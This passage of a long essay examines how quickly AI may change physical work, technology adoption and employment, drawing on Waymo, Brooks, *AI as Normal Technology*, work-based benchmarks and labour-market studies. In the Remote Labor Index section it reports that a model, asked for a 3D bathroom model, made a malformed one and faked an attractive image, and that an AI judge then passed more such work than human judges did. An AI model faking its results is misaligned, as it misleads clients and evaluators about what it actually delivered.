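Teleoperation also shows that intelligence alone is not enough for physical work. Even when a person controls one of today's robots, it is slow, clumsy and unable to do most of what that person could do by hand. This is partly because an operator with a headset and hand controllers gets less information than the robot's own computer does. An AI connected directly to the motors and sensors could probably do more with the same robot. But the AI still could not feel an object slipping if the fingers had no touch sensors, or lift a patient if the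 motors were too weak.

Data would also remain a limit, though a less strict one. People need far less practice than current robots to learn a new manual task, and an AI that learned as efficiently would not need video from 100,000 homes. It would still have to find out how real materials behave, and testing whether a hinge survives a million movements takes a minimum amount of time, however clever the engineer is. Simulation helps only where someone has already measured the physics accurately.

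Better control software would make robots fall less often, but a full-size robot that lost power beside a child could still injure the child because of its weight. Making robots safe would therefore still require lighter materials, softer joints, wheels or brakes, and regulators would have to be confident in them. Factories would then have to build the robots in enormous numbers. Human-level AI could shorten each of these stages, perhaps by a lot, but serious work on several of them would start only after it arrived. A forecaster who expects AI to match people at mental work in 2027 therefore has good reason to give a later date for physical work, and slow progress in robotics is not evidence against the 2027 date.

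## How long new technology takes to spread

A technology can work well for years before it changes the economy, because people have to buy it, learn to trust it, build what it depends on and reorganise their work around it. The history of driverless cars supports sceptics who expect even very capable AI to have its effects slowly, but the rapid uptake of AI software is partial evidence against them.

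### Brooks's four time scales

In August 2026, Brooks described four processes in the life of a technology, each with its own speed. He thinks many bad predictions come from confusing one with another.

| Process | How long it takes, according to Brooks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 10–20 years from a new idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, sometimes much longer | The artificial neuron of 1960 led to today's language models about 60 years later |
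| Hype | Months | In mid-2025 no San Francisco buses advertised AI agents; a year later nearly all the AI advertisements on buses did |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Bell Labs began the Unix operating system in 1969; its free descendant, Linux, now runs most servers and billions of phones |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of continuous use at scale | Electricity in homes, air travel, shipping containers |

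Once a technique works in the laboratory, researchers often find major improvements about every six months. People who follow AI research may therefore expect hospitals and factories to change just as quickly.

In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks gives an example from his own work. In 1985 he and, independently, two researchers in Toulouse published a way for a robot to correct its map. When the robot recognises a place it has visited before, it can work out how far its position estimates have drifted. Hundreds of people spent the next 20 years improving the method, and it took about 30 years to become practical. Drones and farm robots now depend on it.

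These durations depend heavily on the starting date. Unix and its descendants took about 40 years from 1969 to reach most of the world's computers. But Android, Google's operating system based on Linux, had a billion users by 2014, six years after the first Android phone went on sale. At the start of those six years, the product was finished and customers already wanted phones. Brooks also chose his examples from memory rather than surveying technologies systematically, so his figures of 20 and 50 years are rough guides based on long experience.

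Brooks's 2017 essay also discussed Amara's law, named after the futurist Roy Amara, which holds that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. GPS is an example. The US military began launching GPS satellites in 1978 to help it place bombs precisely. It first used the system in war in 1991 and nearly cancelled the programme several times before accepting its value in the early 2000s. GPS now helps to synchronise the electricity grid and helps farmers decide which seeds to plant where, uses that its designers never considered.

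Amara's law gives no dates, which makes it hard to apply to AI. Brooks thought in 2017 that people were overestimating AI in the short run and would probably underestimate it in the long run, but he admitted that the question was how long the long run is. AI's short run ended long ago if it began with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, but it could last another decade if it began with ChatGPT in 2022.

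### Driverless cars

In 1987 Brooks attended a talk about a car, developed by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns, that had driven itself on a freeway outside Munich. Twenty years later, six of the 11 finalists in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, completed a 60-mile course of mock city streets without drivers. The contest persuaded many people that self-driving cars could be practical, and by 2017 car and technology executives were promising them within a few years. Brooks keeps a list of 20 of those promises, and none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 came true on time.

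Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, now runs a real service. It had 3,000 vehicles in February and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). A November recall covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Brooks wrote in August that Waymo was licensed to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, but that was close to its whole US fleet at the time. Bloomberg estimated just over 1,200 in the San Francisco area, according to Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). The smaller number strengthens Brooks's point that the service is tiny compared with the city's traffic.

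Waymo's robotaxi service has spread faster than the company planned. Its target for 2026 was ten cities. In *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, Compton (2026) counted 14 by September, although Herger counts 13 metropolitan areas. Some cities opened gradually. In San Diego and Tampa, Waymo began admitting people from a waiting list in September, then announced in *From the road* (2026) on 14 October that anyone there could hail a car.

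In February 2026, Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week, or roughly 210 million a year. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo drove about one mile in 16,000. Its fleet tripled from 1,500 cars in May 2025 to November 2026, doubling about every 11 months. If its mileage doubled every year from February 2026, Waymo would drive a tenth of all American miles by late 2036, almost 50 years after the Munich talk.

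Waymo wants to grow faster than that. It plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, which would require its fleet to double about every six months (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its interim target is 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Six weeks before that deadline, it had just over half that number.

### The people behind the cars

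Waymo says that about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time to help its cars. In February, that was one agent for every 43 cars. The agents do not steer, but respond to requests from the car's software, which can reject their advice. Brooks counts these agents, the gig workers who shut doors, and the customer service staff whom passengers can call. Other staff clean the cars and plug them in. A human taxi driver does nearly all the work that these groups do.

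Nobody outside Waymo knows how often its cars ask for help. Brooks wrote in January that people believed it was every few miles, but Waymo's figures make that doubtful. In February the fleet drove about 340 miles for every hour an agent was on duty. At one request every three miles, each agent would have had to answer one every 32 seconds on average. That is possible if most requests take a few seconds, but a lower rate seems more likely. In February, Senator Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often humans intervene. Waymo's public account gives the number of agents but not the number of requests.

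A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how Waymo's reliance on human agents can fail. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law requires, but sometimes sends an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests at once that the agents fell behind. Stationary cars blocked busy junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. It later said the confirmation rule dated from its early deployment, and that it was giving the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

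Waymo's staffing works only if the cars run into trouble at different times. Suppose each car needs help once an hour and each request takes a minute. An agent responsible for 43 cars is busy for 43 minutes of every hour. If a power cut triples the number of requests, each agent gets more than two hours of work every hour, and the queue keeps growing. A trial with a few dozen cars would hardly reveal this problem, because a handful of engineers could handle all the requests.

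Roadworks have been harder to solve. Miller (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* that Waymo stopped using freeways after more than a dozen incidents in which cars entered closed construction zones. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said three cars had driven into restricted zones near Burlingame and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

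Driverless cars are probably slower to spread than most uses of AI. Each one costs a lot to build, needs a depot and a charger, and can kill someone, so regulators have good reason to move carefully. A program that drafts emails has none of these problems. AI that prescribes drugs or controls a power station is more like the cars, and will probably go through a similar series of permits, rare failures and retreats.

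### AI as normal technology

The most influential version of the general argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They argue that it may transform society, but that people can remain in control of it and its main economic effects will take decades. In a 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

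They treat inventing new AI methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate stages, each with its own speed limit. A new language model is an invention, and a program that uses it to summarise patients' records is a product. A hospital still has to buy the program, check it and change how its wards work. Faster progress in models directly speeds up only the first stage.

Caution is one limit on how quickly new technology spreads in high-risk work. The 2025 essay gives the example of a tool from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in actual hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. A hospital that has been through this will want a long trial of the next tool, even if that tool is excellent.

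Reorganisation can take longer still. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, but they often waited to do this until they needed a new building.

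Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, though they report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers leading AI agents produced in their first tests of open-ended research. Despite AI's progress since the 2025 essay, their main conclusion is still that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than its abilities will.

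Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. They think the analysis should start with such delays, because people can then ask whether trials could be faster without becoming less safe. Brooks, by contrast, makes the decades that adoption takes sound almost fixed. Companies developed, tested and won authorisation for the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year, when a new vaccine had typically taken about ten years. Governments paid for factories before the trial results were in, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. Institutions can therefore move much faster when the need is urgent, although few uses of AI will be that urgent.

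### How fast people have taken up AI

ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users two months after its release in November 2022. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. By their comparison, internet use had reached 20% two years after the internet opened to commercial traffic, and personal computer use had reached 20% after three years.

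If deployment at scale means that a large share of the public uses a product, Brooks's figure of 20 years was far too long for chatbots. They spread quickly because people already had phones and internet connections, and because the basic version was free, whereas a personal computer in 1984 cost thousands of dollars. Nearly all AI software has these advantages, but humanoid robots don't, because manufacturers have to build each one.

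Many workers use generative AI, but for a small share of their working hours. In the same economists' survey, workers used it for 4.1% of their hours in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025. Companies have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. When the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, 3.7% said yes in autumn 2023 and 9.7% in August 2025. An employee can try a chatbot in five minutes, whereas a firm has to consider security, contracts and who is responsible for mistakes.

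The two figures for working hours can be extrapolated to very different futures. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach about 17% at the end of 2030, close to the 18% that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast. If it keeps growing by the same proportion each year, it will reach about 59%. Most technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, so the faster path is not absurd, though it would be very fast for a change in how people work.

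AI companies' revenue has grown faster than any of these measures. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached an annual rate of $100 billion, but that was less than 0.1% of world output, which is well over $100 trillion a year. Much of the demand comes from programmers, who can install a new tool themselves and check its work by running the code. If revenue tripled every year, it would pass a tenth of world output in a little over four years, but that would require many other industries to change how they work as readily as software companies have.

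The figures therefore contradict the simple objection that people always take decades to adopt a new technology. They are consistent with the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* that many people try AI quickly but organisations take much longer to rebuild their work around it. Electricity followed the same course in factories.

### Whether AI could do the work of its own deployment

People who expect rapid change reply that sufficiently capable AI would remove many of these delays itself. Installing new software takes so long largely because skilled people have to connect it to old databases, rewrite procedures and train staff, and human-level AI could do all of that. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that nobody has explained why AI could not learn any human task, including managing other AI systems. If AI can't do a task yet, a company can record people doing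 it and train the next model on the recordings.

New companies could also avoid the slow reorganisation of old ones. A firm that starts with AI in most roles has no old procedures to replace, and if it is much cheaper, its competitors must adapt or lose customers. AI companies are some evidence that willing organisations can change quickly. Anthropic, for example, handed most of its coding to AI within four years of ChatGPT's release. However, the staff of these companies build the technology, understand it unusually well and have strong reasons to use it.

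Some delays would remain no matter how capable AI became. A trial of whether a drug helps patients survive for five years takes at least five years, unless regulators accept earlier signs as a substitute. Courts have to decide who pays when an AI system causes harm, and voters may object to using AI at all. Even with perfect software, Waymo would still have needed permits, cars and charging stations.

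How much time AI could save depends on how much of the delay comes from work it can speed up. Suppose an industry would normally take 20 years to adopt a technology: 12 for technical work and retraining, and eight for trials, legal decisions and construction. If AI made the first part ten times faster and left the second unchanged, adoption would take about nine years, which is less than half as long but still far longer than the year or two that the boldest forecasts imply. The saving could be much larger in an industry with few legal or physical constraints, such as advertising.

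Brooks rejects the idea that AI will spread faster than earlier technologies. When a reader of his August post asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps to ten years, he called this the "this time is different" mistake and said people had made it about every technology in his examples. He thinks the only reason to believe it now is a wish to be living at a special time.

His reply is mostly a claim about the reader's motives, though it is a fair warning, because people said the same about many technologies that then took decades to spread. There is evidence for the reader's suggestion. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how 15 technologies spread through 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. They adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones, and the uptake of chatbots fits that trend.

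The spread of earlier technologies is a good guide to how quickly AI will spread while it still needs people to fit it into an organisation, as the systems of 2026 do. It is a weaker guide for human-level AI, which could plan its own installation and train staff, unlike a steam engine or electric motor. This difference is a reason to expect faster adoption only once human-level AI exists.

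## From automated tasks to lost jobs

Even employers that adopt AI quickly may end up employing fewer people, the same number or more. Predictions that computers would cause mass unemployment go back to the 1950s. Most failed, some because the machines could not do the work and others because a machine can do many of a job's tasks without replacing the person who holds it.

### Job-loss forecasts since the 1950s

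When companies began buying computers, many people feared the machines would take over all jobs. Brooks cites the 1957 film *Desk Set*, in which the staff of a research library expect a new computer to replace them. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It warned that automated production would need less and less human labour and urged the government to guarantee everyone an income. A national commission reported in 1966 that automation destroyed particular jobs but total unemployment depended mainly on demand in the whole economy. By then US unemployment had fallen below 4%, from nearly 7% in 1961. American employers had about 58 million people on their payrolls in 1964 and have almost 160 million now.

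Those totals don't show the losses some workers suffered. The economist James Bessen found that automation had eliminated only one of about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, the elevator operator. But workers can lose their jobs even when their occupation survives. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied the replacement of telephone operators by mechanical switches in many American cities between 1920 and 1940. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young women. Young women in later years mostly found other work, but women who were already operators were less likely to have a job ten years later, and those who had one often earned less.

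In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read descriptions of 70 occupations and judged whether a computer could do all the tasks in each. They then trained a statistical model to predict those judgements from nine measures of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill an occupation requires. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and 47% of workers were in occupations that scored above 70%. Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear.

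Critics objected that the method treated everyone with the same job title alike. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey in which workers described their own tasks. Many people in "high-risk" occupations also did things that were hard to automate, and the estimated share of US jobs at high risk fell to 9%. Frey and Osborne's model also produced strange results, such as a 98% probability of automation for fashion models.

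The longer of Frey and Osborne's two periods runs until 2033, but the results so far are mixed. The model gave telemarketers a 99% probability of automation, and their number has fallen by more than half. Accountants and auditors scored 94%, yet the number on US payrolls rose from about 1.1 million in 2013 to more than 1.4 million in 2023. Developers of application software scored only 4%, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The model therefore predicted poorly which work AI would learn to do first, regardless of how many jobs are eventually automated.

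In a 2017 essay, Brooks attacked a chart in a news story that apparently showed the number of US grounds and maintenance workers falling from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. Frey and Osborne had given landscaping and groundskeeping workers a 95% probability of being automatable, and 5% of a million is 50,000. Whoever drew the chart probably turned a 95% chance that the work could be automated into a loss of 95% of the jobs. Brooks pointed out that no robots were doing these jobs and that nobody had realistically demonstrated one that could. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still counts about 1.3 million grounds maintenance workers, including the self-employed, roughly as many as in 2016.

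In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years have now passed. The Neiman Health Policy Institute counted about 37,500 US radiologists in 2023 and expects more than 47,000 by 2055. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, had 55% more radiologists that year than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of reading images, and that he believed he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

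Hinton was partly right about the technology. By 2025 US regulators had authorised more than 700 AI tools for radiology, and some match specialists at spotting particular conditions. His advice to stop training radiologists was still bad, because hospitals are short of them, and the shortage would be worse if medical students had listened to him.

In the best-known recent forecast, Dario Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Brooks's test of how many machines already do the work gives a very different result here than for grounds workers, because AI already writes code and answers customers' questions on a large scale. That makes the forecast more plausible than the 2017 chart, though it doesn't show that half the jobs will disappear.

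### Why exposure to AI is not job loss

Researchers often measure task exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. They estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half. These figures don't show whether employers will need fewer people.

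Radiologists, for example, spend only 36% of their time reading images, according to one study. They also advise other doctors, talk to patients, supervise scans and teach. Even an AI that read every image perfectly would leave them with most of their work. If it also made scans cheaper and quicker, doctors would probably order more of them.

Whether extra demand makes up for the saved time depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose that AI takes over 60% of the hours in a job at no cost. A worker then needs only 0.4 hours for what used to take an hour, so output per worker rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. If the price falls in step, it drops to 40% of its old level. Economists describe customers' response by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If *s* is the share of hours that AI takes over and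 *e* is the elasticity, assumed constant, then

new employment ÷ old employment = (1 − *s*)^(1 − *e*)

| Price elasticity of demand | Change in employment if AI takes over 60% of hours | Change if AI takes over 90% of hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (customers buy no more than before) | −60% | −90% |
| 0.5 | −37% | −68% |
| 1 | none | none |
| 1.5 | +58% | +216% |

Demand for tax returns is probably near the top of the table, since people don't file more of them when the price falls. Demand for software may be much nearer the bottom. The elasticity can also change over time. According to Bessen, machines replaced 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in nineteenth-century America, yet the number of weavers grew, because people who had owned very few clothes bought many more. Once most people had enough clothes, further automation reduced the number of jobs.

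The calculation probably underestimates job losses in one respect. Wages are only part of most prices, so the price usually falls by a smaller percentage than the labour needed. If wages make up half the price and the other costs stay the same, saving 60% of the labour cuts the price by 30%. With an elasticity of 1, customers then buy 43% more and employment falls by 43%. The elasticity would have to be about 2.6 to keep everyone in work. On the other hand, AI is not free, and people have to spend some of the time it saves checking its output. The formula also covers only one occupation. Customers who pay less for tax returns have more to spend on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere.

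All of this assumes that some tasks are left for people. If AI takes over 99% of the working hours, a hundredfold increase in sales would keep the same number of workers busy. But if AI does all the work, the company could meet any extra demand with more AI, so higher sales wouldn't create work for people. The history of weaving is therefore a poor guide to what happens once AI can do every task.

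People could still find work in that case. Some customers would want a human musician or nurse, and the law might require a human judge. People might also keep jobs that AI could do better, if computing power were so scarce that companies preferred to use it for more valuable work. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which Herbert Simon relied on in 1960. But it protects employment better than pay. A worker who costs $30 an hour can't keep that wage for long if AI does the same work for $2, unless AI is in short supply.

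### Tests built from paid work

Exposure studies estimate what AI could do in principle. Two newer benchmarks test AI on pieces of paid work and compare its output with that of professionals.

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, tests AI on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one of them, which is to make a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing where every microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker goes, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

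In the first results, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The appearance of its work may have helped Claude Opus 4.1, which won outright on 48% of the tasks that called for a PowerPoint file but on only 14% of those that called for plain text, where layout matters little, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025).

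More recent scores compare models only with one another. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, instead of a win rate against professionals. In the latest ratings from Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, but two other companies' models are within ten points of it, well inside the margin of error. Opus 5.5 is 266 points above the reference model, which is fixed at 1,600, so it would win about 82% of comparisons between the two. The ratings don't measure how often it would beat an accountant or an engineer.

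A win rate of 85% does not mean that AI could do 85% of these jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) says that progress on such tests will probably go along with real usefulness, but argues that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate a whole profession. The person who wrote the task had already found out what the client needed and collected the files. Much of an accountant's work is finding missing information, such as a second bank account that the client forgot to mention.

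OpenAI's own data on business customers suggest that GDPval scores only weakly predict how fast use of AI grows. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that departments tended to increase their use of the strongest models faster where GPT-5.6 scored higher on the department's tasks in GDPval. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, so the scores account for about 12% of the variation in growth. With so few departments, this correlation could easily be due to chance.

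The Remote Labor Index is a harder test. Its 240 projects are complete jobs that freelancers had been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, or $600 each on average. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. The index leaves out work that requires a team or ongoing contact with the client. Human judges compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

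When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. In July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, by Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder reports 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 新智元, explains that the testers had finished only 218 projects at that point, and that the score would be 14.6% if the model failed the rest. The testers probably completed the remaining projects later, since 38 successes out of 240 would give 15.8%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after this round of testing.

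Part of the improvement came from the set-up. A second AI agent now inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 a project, a quarter of the average price of the human work. Even so, none of the three Fable 5 samples that the Center for AI Safety displays was good enough to deliver. Fable 5's engagement ring, for example, had crudely rounded prongs. When GPT-5.5 was asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and pictures of it, it produced a malformed model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture.

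Faked results of this kind help explain why the testers still need human judges. An AI judge that had agreed with people about older models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. The judge would have had to open the 3D file to see that the bathroom was fake.

The index is also relevant to forecasts that extend METR's time horizon. AI was no less likely to succeed on the index's projects that had taken a person longer. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can do in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Task length predicts difficulty well in software, but a forecaster can't assume that AI able to do month-long programming projects will be able to do short jobs in every other field.

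### What has happened to employment

Freelance work is a good place to look for early effects, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't post the job. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports figures for Upwork, the platform that supplied the Remote Labor Index's freelancers. The data firm Vollna analysed more than 2.2 million postings from 2025 and found that writing projects had fallen by 32% and translation projects by 20%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for all projects. Upwork's managers said AI was mainly affecting contracts of $500 or less.

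AI can therefore reduce demand for freelancers even though it fails most of the larger commissions in the index, because clients can do many small jobs themselves with a chatbot. But these counts come from one platform and have no comparison group, so clients may have gone elsewhere or cut spending for other reasons. *Work at the Frontier*, a November study by OpenAI and Upwork, emphasises that demand is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. Both companies have an interest in that message, though it is compatible with the losses in writing and translation.

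Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to compare workers of the same age in jobs with more and less exposure to AI. By September 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 16% relative to people of the same age in less exposed jobs, after allowing for anything that affected a whole firm, such as a drop in its sales. Employment of experienced workers had held steady.

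*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026), the team's August update, reports that on a simpler measure the gap for young workers was 19% in June 2026, up from 15% a year earlier. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it appears mostly where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work. Jobs that depend on textbook knowledge have lost young workers, while jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice have added experienced ones. This fits current models' weakness at learning from experience.

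The 19% gap compares employment in the exposed jobs with employment in less exposed jobs, so it is not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. If employment in less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean that employment in the exposed jobs had fallen by about 11%. The update also lists several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the trends began before many people used generative AI, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the data from ADP's customers. The estimates that account for changes at whole firms have become more sensitive to the exact method. The researchers say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

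The pattern is similar in France. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in exposed occupations. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively was not significantly different from that at other firms. Comparing firms can miss job losses, however, because a company that uses AI may take customers from one that doesn't, which then cuts jobs.

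Studies of the whole workforce have found little change. In October 2025 Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab compared how quickly the mix of occupations in the US had changed since ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed over the same length of time after computers and the internet reached workplaces. It was changing only slightly faster after ChatGPT, and the change had begun before ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average effects on either larger than about 1%. Their data end in 2024, before companies had useful AI agents.

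These results are consistent with the payroll study, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. Suppose there would otherwise be four million of them in the United States. A 19% shortfall would be 760,000 people, or about 0.5% of all workers, which is too small to stand out in national figures.

Asking workers and companies directly gives less reliable numbers. In a summer 2026 YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said AI had helped them gain a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The 3% is only about 38 people, and workers can't report jobs that employers never advertised. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, US companies blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026. That is about 1% of the roughly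 ten million layoffs in a normal half-year. Companies may blame AI to make ordinary cost-cutting look modern, or avoid mentioning it to escape criticism.

Research on industrial robots covers a longer period. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, some with many jobs in industries that were adopting robots, such as carmaking, and others with few. To exclude purely American causes, they predicted each industry's use of robots from the same industry's use of them in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Because the method compares areas with one another, the national effect depends on further assumptions about how much the rest of the country gained from cheaper goods.

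Robots had different effects elsewhere. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that each robot in Germany eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but services added about as many. Factories mostly kept their existing workers and hired fewer young people, much as employers in the American and French AI studies appear to have done. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 17 countries and found higher productivity but no significant fall in total hours worked, although low-skilled workers' share of hours fell. Automation can therefore harm particular towns or age groups without reducing total employment.

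### Which objections also apply to job losses

AI can displace some workers without matching people's general abilities. Welding robots and similar machines have no general intelligence, yet they reduced employment in parts of the United States. The objection that success on tests doesn't show broad competence therefore matters much more for some jobs than for others. It is a good reason to expect hospitals to keep radiologists, whose work combines many kinds of task. But clients who are happy with a machine's translation won't care whether it understood the text, so the objection gives little reason to expect people who translate routine documents to keep their work.

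Doubts about extending trends, or about AI speeding up its own development, weaken forecasts that AI will soon take most jobs much more than they weaken forecasts of losses in customer service or junior programming. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, companies would still spend years finding uses for the systems they already have. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs could come true in this way without human-level AI. But losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs by mid-2030 would require much faster change than the payroll data show so far. If the gap for young workers kept widening by four percentage points a year, it would be about 35% by then, and that figure covers only highly exposed jobs and compares them with other jobs.

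The limits of robots and the slow pace of deployment are strong reasons to doubt that AI will replace workers on a mass scale in the next few years, but not to doubt that human-level AI in software could arrive soon. Employment changes only after employers start using a system, so stable employment in 2026 is weak evidence against forecasts of human-level AI in 2027 or 2028.

The argument that cheaper work creates more demand applies only to jobs, and it weakens as AI improves, because it depends on some of the work still requiring people. Someone who doubts that human-level AI is near can reasonably expect employment in many occupations to grow despite automation, as it did in nineteenth-century weaving. Anyone who predicts the same while expecting human-level AI within a few years has to explain which tasks would still require people.

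Mertens and colleagues examined whether AI's abilities arrive in "crashing waves", with sudden jumps on a narrow set of tasks, or in "rising tides", with steady improvement across many. They found little evidence of sudden jumps in the thousands of workplace tasks they studied. Steady improvement would give workers in an exposed occupation more time to notice that AI was catching up, but it would also affect many occupations at once, leaving fewer safe ones to move to.
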